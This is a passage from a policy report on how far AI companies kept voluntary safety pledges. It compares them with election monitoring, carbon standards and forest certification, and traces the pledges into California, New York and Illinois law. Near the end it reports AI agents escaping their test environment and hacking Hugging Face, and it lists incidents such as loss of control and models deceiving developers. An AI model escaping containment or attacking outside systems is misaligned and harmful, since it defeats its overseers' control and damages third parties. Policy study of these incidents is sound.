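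Lenient election observers have become more common. In *Zombies Ahead*, Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) collected data on 141 monitoring groups and found that observers neither willing nor able to report fraud attended about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed roughly level. In 2005, many organisations signed a declaration of principles for election observers that included a way to hold one another accountable. But groups could keep observing without signing, and Kelley reported that the declaration had not ended disagreements among observers.

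A shared text was therefore not enough while the governments being monitored could choose their own monitors. But Pratt's earlier study found that elections improved in states that gained access to a new observer body. A wider choice of monitors may encourage some governments to run better elections and others to look for a monitor that will approve the elections they already run.

### Carbon rules that converged

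Private carbon standards multiplied even faster than election observers, but many of them converged on one public set of rules. Companies use these standards to measure their emissions or to count *offsets*, which are credits for emissions that a project elsewhere has avoided. *Order out of Chaos* (Green, 2013) identified thirty private standards that operated in at least two countries. Nearly three-quarters dated from 2005 to 2009, after the Kyoto Protocol took effect.

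Green then checked which other rules each standard recognised, either by accepting their credits or by borrowing their methods. She used the organisations' websites and rulebooks, and an email survey that 26 of the 30 answered. Adding the outside rules that they recognised gave a network of 41 standards. Most had few links to one another. Among the offset standards, only about 14% of the possible links existed.

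The links that did exist were mostly to a few standards, above all the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's scheme for funding projects in developing countries. Across the network, 37.5% of standards recognised its rules, as did 79% of those that covered offsets, far higher shares than for any other public rules.

Green gives two reasons. Kyoto's future was uncertain, and a private standard that matched its rules was more likely to remain usable under whatever law came next. Standard-setters also needed their standards to look credible to the companies buying offsets, which feared embarrassment if the credits turned out to be worthless. Standard-setters therefore sought links with respected standards, and 89% of offset standards required outside verification. Some governments later relied on private standards. Australia recognised two, and California based the offset rules for its emissions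 trading system on a third.

Convergence did not necessarily make the rules good. Green inferred quality largely from recognition and from interviews with people in the business, one of whom said that competition had improved the standards. She did not measure whether the offsets reduced emissions. Keohane and Victor criticised the Clean Development Mechanism's doubtful credits, and overlap can spread weak rules as well as strong ones. The carbon case does show that competing organisations may copy a shared text without being ordered to, if they expect the law to follow it and their customers care about credibility.

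### Competing forest labels

In forestry, an industry scheme became more like the stricter scheme it was set up alongside. Environmental groups, businesses and social activists founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to reach a global forest agreement at the Earth Summit in Rio. The FSC certifies that wood comes from well-managed forests. The American Forest and Paper Association, an industry group, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a code of conduct for its own members. The SFI's early standards resembled the FSC's in some respects but were more favourable to industrial forestry.

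According to *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S*, the SFI then added outside certification and a product label in 2002, and an independent board took control. An international certification body endorsed it in 2005, and in 2007 it became fully independent of the industry association. In a simple race to the bottom, the FSC would instead have loosened its rules to compete with its less strict rival.

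Competition for credibility is a plausible explanation, though nobody can observe what the SFI would have done without the FSC. Research that Green reviews, some of it on forestry, suggests reasons a lenient scheme might tighten its rules. Customers may want a label that guarantees something, suppliers may want protection from campaigners, and governments may favour certain labels when they buy goods. But a lenient label can attract landowners who would otherwise have met the stricter standard.

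Researchers have disagreed for years about whether competition raised forest standards overall. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) found that many of them were using different ideas of strictness. Suppose a scheme requires landowners to "protect streams". It could become stricter by adding a rule on pesticides, by specifying a ten-metre strip of trees along each stream, or by widening that strip to twenty metres. One scheme may add more topics while its rival sets tougher limits on the topics it already covers, so two researchers can disagree about which is stricter without either being wrong. The same problem arises in comparing AI pledges, because a later pledge may cover more subjects without committing a company to more on any of them.

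Both American schemes tightened at least some of their written requirements, but *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) notes that the environmental effects of the different standards remain unclear. Outside audits do not settle the question, because forest managers can choose among competing certifiers, some of which may apply the same standard more strictly than others. The owner of a label can exclude certifiers that are too lenient, a power that nobody has over election observers.

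### What companies did after joining

A stricter text matters only if companies act on it. The UN Global Compact allows a test of selective compliance, although it cannot show the effect of overlap because it is a single pledge. Its members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then report on its progress every year, but the Compact does not verify the reports. Until the rules changed in 2009, a new member could go four years without filing a report before the Compact removed it.

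Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 US companies between 2000 and 2010, 42 of which joined the UN Global Compact. They used ratings that record "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A company can earn strengths for policies and programmes, such as a recycling scheme, even if these achieve little. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour controversies, which usually cost more to fix. Earlier research had linked the environmental concerns to measured pollution but found no such link for the strengths.

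The researchers compared how companies' scores changed after joining with how other companies' scores changed over the same years. Members' strengths, which are cheaper to improve, rose by about 1.5 standard deviations more than other companies' (a standard deviation measures how widely companies' scores vary). But their concerns, which are more expensive to reduce, also rose by about 0.7 standard deviations more.

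The result needs some caution because it rests on only 42 members. Those companies already had more concerns than others before they joined, perhaps because companies with a damaged reputation have more reason to sign. Membership may also attract attention, leading analysts to record problems they would otherwise have missed. Berliner and Prakash used several statistical methods to deal with these possibilities, but the data are still better evidence that joining failed to fix costly problems than that it caused them.

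Outside monitoring appears to have made the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more effective. Research cited by Berliner and Prakash found that in the programme's early years, members did little more for the environment than they would have done anyway. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that members began to pollute less than non-members after the programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005. This comes close to isolating the effect of monitoring, since the industry and the programme stayed the same, although other things may have changed at about that time. Audits do not always have this effect. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, was associated with better legal compliance at American facilities in one study but not at British facilities in another.

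None of these studies tests whether a company behaves better after joining another scheme. *Market Masquerades?* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2023) comes closest. It covers the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large firms listed in London, from 2011 to 2021. The researchers gave each company one score that rose when it joined any of ten outside climate schemes, such as an emissions disclosure programme, and another that rose when it adopted any of eight internal measures, such as charging itself a carbon price. The scores gave more weight to schemes that dealt directly with the emissions in question. The researchers then looked for changes in emissions relative to sales.

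Each additional scheme or measure had little or no effect on a company's direct emissions, such as those from its factories and vehicles, but there was some improvement in indirect emissions from the energy it bought. Switching electricity supplier may be easier than rebuilding a factory, in which case the pattern resembles the one in the Global Compact. Coen and colleagues also cite an estimate that 70–80% of the pledges in a group of international climate initiatives duplicated one another, which may partly explain why an extra one added so little. Their test is only an approximate guide to AI pledges, because it includes internal measures that are not pledges and cannot distinguish schemes that repeat each other from schemes that serve different purposes.

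### How far the AI pledges resemble these cases

Private carbon standards followed Kyoto's rules partly because those rules might have legal value later. The White House list gave the AI pledges a shared text, but companies had less reason to expect it to gain legal value because the commitments were only a stopgap. The EU code is closer to the carbon case because it is linked to the AI Act.

Independent monitoring of AI pledges was weaker. The White House commitments had none, and the OECD's scheme relies on companies' own reports, as the Global Compact does. Where nobody issued official verdicts, companies could not use a favorable one to answer a critical one, and several monitors could not strengthen a criticism by agreeing on it. Outside testing could produce both effects, but a company that picks its own testers is in much the same position as a government that invites its own election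 observers.

AI customers also have less reason than offset buyers to care whether a company keeps its promises. An offset buyer pays for a claim that emissions fell, so the offset is worthless if the claim is false. A business that buys access to an AI model can use it just as well if the developer skipped a promised test for weapons risks. The business may still care about security or its own legal liability, but many of the harms the pledges address would fall on other people. Customer pressure will therefore probably work better for some promises than for others.

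AI also differs in how few companies are involved. Berliner and Prakash could compare 42 members with more than 2,900 non-members. Only sixteen companies made the original Seoul commitments, and most leading Western developers accepted several pledges, so researchers have no large group of similar non-signatories to compare them with. However, a few researchers can read every company's safety framework, which would be impossible with thousands of landowners or factories. Each absence also matters more than in forestry, where a label can do without any one landowner, because a pledge may miss some of the most dangerous models if one leading AI developer stays out.

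Improvements as slow as those in other fields may also come too late for AI. The SFI took five years to go from introducing outside certification to full independence from its industry association. All six AI pledges appeared within two years, while developers kept releasing new generations of models. Emissions researchers can measure the same gases in 2011 and 2021, but a test that reveals a dangerous ability in one AI model may be too easy to reveal much about the next. A company can therefore keep to the wording of an old testing promise while the test becomes less useful.

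## How far did companies keep their AI pledges, and did those that signed more keep more?

By the end of 2024, companies that had accepted the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping, on average, a little over half of them. Those that had also accepted other pledges had generally published more evidence. The pledges may have reinforced each other, but the companies with the most pledges were also the leading developers, which had other reasons to do safety work and more staff to write about it.

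### How researchers scored the White House commitments

These figures come from Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies that accepted the commitments. They based each of their 30 indicators on a phrase quoted from the text, and gave a company the point only if its own publications showed it had done what the phrase describes. They accepted evidence up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

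The researchers also wrote a test for each phrase. To get the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce reported nineteen internal exercises but did not show that they covered those areas, so it got no point. To pass the test for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Other researchers could reasonably have set different tests.

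Two of the four authors separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each, and agreed on 75.6% of them. Two people awarding points at random, at the study's overall rate, would agree about half the time, so the actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. All four authors then discussed the 117 disputed scores, an average of seven per company. A gap of one or two indicators between companies, at 3.3 percentage points each, therefore means little, but a gap of ten is much harder to attribute to the scorers' judgement.

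### What the companies had done

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had much less time than the others to publish anything.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that leading AI developers founded in July 2023, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also compared the seven companies that signed in July 2023, which averaged 69.0%, with the eight that signed that September, which averaged 44.6%. This is nearly the same comparison, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection signed early but scored 36.7%, below the September group's average.

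Scores varied even more between promises. Companies averaged 92.2% for labelling AI-made images and sound, 64% for public reporting, 55% for research on societal risks and 53% for sharing information. They averaged about 35% each for red-teaming, work on society's greatest challenges, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission.

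The public reporting scores are the most revealing because the companies had specifically promised to publish. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps promote them. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Cohere, for example, reported tests for toxic and biased output but none for severe risks such as help with weapons. The commitment lets companies withhold details that would be dangerous to release, and some models may have fallen outside its scope. Even so, it is hard to explain most of the missing reports by assuming that companies did the work well but kept it private.

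Wang and colleagues mention one earlier check, by *MIT Technology Review*, on the pledge's first anniversary. The magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It also found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Its evidence was thinner because it relied on the companies' own brief answers.

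### Two discrepancies in the figures

Wang and colleagues report two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models. Their scoring grid gives Palantir all three security points by default, which brings the average across the sixteen companies to 22.9%. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average is 17%. The lower figure better describes what companies had shown they were doing, since no company earned full marks by publishing evidence.

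The other discrepancy is in the list of company scores, which averages 52.5% instead of 53.3%. Adobe's printed score of 36.7% matches the researchers' thirty individual scores for the company, which add up to eleven points and each come with a reason, although changing it to 50.0% would correct the average.

The four missing points belong to two other companies, Palantir and Scale AI. Palantir has 36.7% in the list and 46.7% in the grid, because the list leaves out its three default points. Scale AI has 36.7% in the list and 40.0% in the grid. The grid gives it an extra point for sharing safety information with other companies, although the written explanation says it did not earn that point. The published averages match the grid. Neither discrepancy affects the ranking of the top six companies or the wide gap between them and the rest.

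### Why a score is not a measure of compliance

Eight of the sixteen companies received all four points for labelling AI-made images and sound only because their flagship models produced neither. Inflection's total of eleven points included those four and one for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency convened and all sixteen companies had joined.

These default points help the lowest-scoring companies most. Leaving out the four labelling indicators for companies they don't apply to lowers Anthropic's score only from 80.0% to 76.9%, but Inflection's from 36.7% to 26.9%. The overall average also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Seven of the thirty indicators cover public reporting, and only two cover rewards for reporting flaws. Giving all eight commitments equal weight lowers the average to 49%.

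The scores can also be too low. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and information it gives a government in confidence will not appear on its website. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

A point does not prove good conduct either, because the researchers relied on companies' own accounts and gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with two charities, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The study therefore measures how well companies documented certain activities, not how much safer those activities made their models.

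Some companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta presented its public documents about its models as fulfilling the promise to share information, but the researchers gave it no credit for them under that promise because they were looking for exchanges beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. No one was responsible for settling these disagreements, so each company could go on saying that it had kept its word.

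### Did companies with more pledges score higher?

The table below sets each company's score beside the number of pledges it had accepted by the end of 2024. It counts the White House commitments, the company policies for Bletchley and the Seoul commitments. It leaves out the G7 code, which had no signing procedure, and the EU code, which did not yet exist. It also leaves out Canada's code, because some of the companies now listed as signatories may have joined after the scoring ended.

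| Company | Pledges accepted | Score | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 3 | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 3 | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 3 | 73.3% | Yes |
| Amazon | 3 | 66.7% | Yes |
| Meta | 3 | 66.7% | Yes |
| IBM | 2 | 53.3% | No |
| Cohere | 2 | 43.3% | No |
| Inflection | 2 | 36.7% | No |
| Nvidia | 1 | 50.0% | No |
| Salesforce | 1 | 50.0% | No |
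| Palantir | 1 | 46.7% | No |
| Scale AI | 1 | 40.0% | No |
| Adobe | 1 | 36.7% | No |
| Stability AI | 1 | 36.7% | No |
| Apple | 1 | 13.3% | No |

Companies with more pledges scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.84 (1 would mean that scores rose in a straight line with the number of pledges). But nearly all of the difference is between the six companies with three pledges and everyone else. Companies with two pledges averaged 44.4% and those with one averaged 39.0%, or 43.3% without Apple, which joined late.

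The count involves some judgement. Wang and colleagues note that Inflection also responded to the British government before the Bletchley summit, although it was not among the six companies whose policies were published at the time. Counting that response would put Inflection, which scored 36.7%, in the top group. Including Canada's code would also weaken the pattern, because none of the six highest scorers accepted it, while Cohere, IBM and Salesforce did and scored no higher than average.

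### Why the pattern does not show that pledges worked

Every company in the study had accepted the White House commitments, so the scores cannot show what difference that pledge made. Measuring that would have required scores from similar companies that had not signed, or scores from before July 2023. The study can only compare companies that later accepted other pledges with companies that did not.

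Those two groups differed from the start. The six with policies published for Bletchley were the leading American developers. Such companies face more questions about dangerous models from journalists, customers and their own staff, and they can afford to hire people to test the models and write reports. The six might have scored well without any further pledges. This would be a selection effect, and Wang and colleagues suspect one in their own data. They think the first signatories' business practices probably fitted the commitments better than those of later signatories.

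All six Forum members had three pledges, and no other company did, so the data cannot separate the effect of a third pledge from the effect of being a leading developer. Researchers often deal with selection effects by comparing companies that are alike in other respects, but here there are no Forum members with fewer pledges to use as a comparison. No statistical method can solve this. More companies would help only if some did not fit this pattern, such as a leading developer that had refused most of the pledges.

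The Forum may also have raised its members' scores by publishing technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Membership earned points directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. But those points explain little of the gap. Without the two indicators, Forum members average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%, so the gap narrows only from about 34 percentage points to about 31.

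The Seoul commitments offer another small test, because their main promise, to publish a safety framework, is easy to check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI testing organisation METR, shows twelve companies with published frameworks. Of the original Seoul signatories, seven of the nine that had also accepted the White House commitments are on the list, compared with three of the seven that had not. Companies with more pledges again did better, but with so few companies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction nearly one time in five. The two groups also differ in more than their pledges, since the first is entirely North American and the second is mostly from Asia, Europe and the Gulf.

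In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the best received about a third of the available marks. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework and still produce a weak one, so counting published frameworks makes compliance look better than grading them does.

### When one action counts towards several pledges

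Even a company that clearly kept its promise may have acted for other reasons. When pledges overlap, it is also harder to tell which of them, if any, influenced the company. Wang and colleagues collected evidence until seven months after the Seoul summit, and by then most of the companies that scored well were subject to several texts with similar contents.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with governments, because each had an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to its models before and after release. The agreements are good evidence that the two companies were sharing information. But the Seoul text reproduced by AGORA also commits companies to share more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments, and asks them to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing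 their models. The same agreement could count towards each of these promises.

Scoring the White House and Seoul pledges separately might give each company credit twice for one agreement. A company with more pledges would appear to have kept more promises without having done more work. A fair comparison would require counting the agreement once and then working out what led to it. The White House pledge might have been enough on its own, in which case Seoul added nothing. Or it might have had little effect until Seoul renewed the pressure. The companies might also have signed without any pledge because they wanted the institute's expertise. All three explanations fit the public record.

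Anthropic received its point for guarding against theft by insiders because of its safety policy, which it first published in September 2023. The Seoul summit took place eight months later, so the Seoul pledge did not prompt the policy. The White House pledge or the British request for company policies might have prompted it, or Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

Some of the evidence is older than any of the pledges. The researchers' automated search covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first company signed, and a few points rest on still older sources. Salesforce earned its child-protection point for work described in a 2019 document. Meta earned two points for an AI training course and a climate research partnership that it had described in 2022. Such work may be worthwhile, and a company can keep a promise by continuing what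 it already does, but the promise didn't cause the work to begin.

Four companies also received credit for red-teaming that took place before they made their pledges. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023. All four accepted the White House commitments the following month.

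Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it. They want these reports to show whether the commitment changed the company's behaviour. A company with overlapping pledges would also need to say what it was already doing when it signed each one. Readers could then see whether later pledges led to anything new, though they would still rely on the company's account of its motives.

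### The record since 2024

The most recent broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index covers safety practice in general, including harms that models already cause and preparations for much more powerful systems. It does not test whether companies kept any particular pledge, so its scores can't be read as a continuation of those for the White House commitments.

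No company did well. The table compares the scores with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). On the scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
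| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because a 0.03 drop in its score took it across a grade boundary. The institute had also added two indicators since December. The drops of about half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are more substantial.

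The companies with the most pledges again scored highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have taken part in five of the six pledges described earlier, hold the first three places, and Meta, which accepted three, is fourth. The pattern doesn't hold lower in the ranking. Mistral accepted both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but finished last, behind Alibaba and DeepSeek, which accepted neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. This is the clearest case in either scorecard of a company with several pledges doing worse than companies with few or none.

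The way the institute gathered its evidence may be part of the explanation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five companies completed the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they took the bottom four places. They may have weaker safety practices, but they also gave the experts less information. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. Axios also notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A different panel might have graded all nine companies more generously, without necessarily changing their order.

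According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models reached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A scorecard that measures only compliance with current policies could miss such changes, because a company may find a relaxed rule easier to follow.

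In July 2026, NPR distributed a report based on this finding about companies weakening their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) identifies the study as the institute's index. The broadcast was an interview with an Axios journalist, and Axios published its own article on the index the same day, so the index, the broadcast and the article should count as one piece of evidence. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition of the index as its latest.

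The four companies that retreated were also the four highest scorers in the index, and all had accepted at least three pledges. Accepting several pledges evidently did not stop them from retreating. Their retreat does not show that they were less reliable than the others, because a company that never promised to pause could not weaken that promise. A fair comparison would require knowing how many companies made each promise and how many later abandoned it.

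## Did later pledges strengthen earlier ones and lead to law?

The promise to publish a safety framework and follow it is the best test of whether repeating the pledges strengthened them. It began as a suggestion before the Bletchley summit, became a commitment with a deadline in Seoul, and reappeared in the EU code. In September 2025, California made it law for the largest developers. The promise became more specific over time but lost its most demanding part.

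### From suggestion to statute

Developers began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). British officials suggested similar policies for the Bletchley summit that October. The G7 code, issued a few days later, called for developers to disclose how they manage risk, but not to set thresholds.

The Seoul commitments, which the UK government described as building on Bletchley, were much more specific. Companies had to publish a framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, they also had to give examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk and set thresholds that someone could check a model against. A company that later changed its approach had to publish the change and the reasons for it.

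The EU code turned general aims into procedures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine pledges, laws and proposals, lists the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts.

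California's SB 53 then made following the framework a legal duty. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which lists ten subjects a framework must address. One of them, the risks from models a company uses only internally, is missing from the Seoul text, which refers to developing and deploying models in general.

| Step | What a company had to put in writing | If it changed or broke its policy |
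|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, October 2023 | Its own safety policies in nine areas, in whatever detail it chose | No provision |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Risk thresholds, with reasons and examples, and what it would do if a model reached them | It should explain changes publicly; no penalty |
| EU code, July 2025 | How it would test models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure | The European Commission can enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act |
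| SB 53, September 2025 | Its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment and internal use | It must publish and justify material changes within 30 days; up to $1 million for each violation |

Neither SB 53 nor New York's law includes the Seoul promise, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. An early version of New York's law would have barred the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban.

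CSIS gives the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 made its Mythos model available only to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model could find security flaws in software. The restriction was consistent with the Seoul promise, but no authority could have compelled Anthropic to impose it, and another developer might have decided differently.

### Which companies published a framework, and when

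Some companies had frameworks before Seoul. The UK government acknowledged this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". The table below adds publication months to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Original Seoul signatories | Companies that joined the pledge later |
|---|---|---|
| Published before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024, days before the summit) | None |
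| Published between Seoul and Paris | Naver (mid-2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and, in draft, xAI (all February 2025) | Magic (mid-2024); Nvidia (early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit) |
| Signed, but no framework for severe risks on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when the Seoul summit opened. Seven of them published one by the deadline. Six of those seven did so in the month of the Paris summit, most within about a week of its opening. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The drafters of the EU code were working on similar requirements that winter, but their timetable gave nobody a reason to publish in early February.

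Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 and published policies for Bletchley that October, but none produced a framework of this kind until the Seoul deadline. Besides setting that deadline, the Seoul text named a particular document and described its contents, so the deadline alone may not explain the change. Some companies may also have finished their frameworks earlier and waited for the summit to release them. Even so, the three companies did more to meet a specific promise with a deadline than to meet earlier, looser requests.

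The effect did not last. In December 2025, ten months after the summit, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, all of which had published them by early 2025. Companies that missed the deadline had no new one to meet. Some of the absences may be excusable, since the pledge covers only frontier models. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. But Naver and G42 were not among the leading developers either, and both published frameworks.

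Mistral and IBM later signed the EU code, which includes its own framework requirement. Neither had joined METR's count by December 2025, so there is no sign that a second request persuaded companies that had ignored the first. This is only weak evidence against the idea that later pledges strengthened earlier ones, because the code's requirement applies only to the most advanced models and a company might show its framework to regulators without publishing it in full.

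### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not they sign the code. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against cyberattack. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and the code sets out measures companies can take to fulfil them.

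Signing therefore gives a company a clearer way to satisfy a regulator, which the other pledges do not offer. A company that refuses, as Meta did, has the same duties but must show in some other way that it has met them.

However, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the AI pledges existed, and the Act provides for the code, so the code should not be counted as a pledge that led to law. The pledges could still have influenced the code's contents. CSIS reports that researchers at Oxford found a great deal of agreement between the code's safety measures and the frameworks that companies had already published. The code's drafters could draw on those frameworks, but companies revising their frameworks could also draw on drafts of the code, so the agreement does not show which influenced the other.

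### What SB 53 makes enforceable

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

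If a company's framework promised outside testing for weapons risks before every major release and the company skipped it once, critics could complain under the Seoul commitments, while the attorney general could sue under SB 53. But if the framework had said only that the company would "consider" outside testing, there might be no violation. SB 53 makes a company's promises binding but doesn't specify how strong they must be. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

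Under SB 53, companies can also weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification. This rule would permit the retreats the Future of Life Institute recorded from earlier promises to pause. But the law does turn the Seoul promise to explain such changes into a legal duty with a deadline. The maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for these duties, so a public court case may deter companies more than the fine.

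American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this design, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a fixed computing threshold can also become outdated: if developers learn to build better models with less computing, a law for "the very most advanced" systems could miss some of them. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three notable models exceeded 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more exceeded 10^25, the level at which the EU's four further duties begin. Outside estimates may miss some of the computing that SB 53 counts, and Anthropic publishes a document to comply with the law although none of its models is among the three.

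### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the rewritten version as closely tracking California's SB 53. The main differences are that companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

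Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce it. California's law protects whistleblowers, employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, but New York's legislators removed the whistleblower provisions from theirs.

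Illinois added regular outside checks through SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied or materially deviated, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

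These audits address a gap in the pledges, since none of the White House, Seoul or G7 texts required a company to let an independent auditor check its conduct every year. They have the same limit as SB 53, because following a weak framework does not show that a company's models are safe. Illinois kept its audit requirement, whereas CSIS found that legislators in New York and California removed mandatory outside evaluation or auditing from their bills before the final text.

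### How California's law is working

SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed guide to the law's implementation so far. They regard the law as a way to collect evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, while public bodies gain ways to check what the companies say.

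Singer and colleagues think the law is a critical first step, but that much depends on choices California has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to build its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports, so although they know the subject well, they are not detached observers of the law.

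In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the episode fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The other qualifying incidents are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Companies do not always have to report near misses, though regulators may learn a good deal from them about how a system fails.

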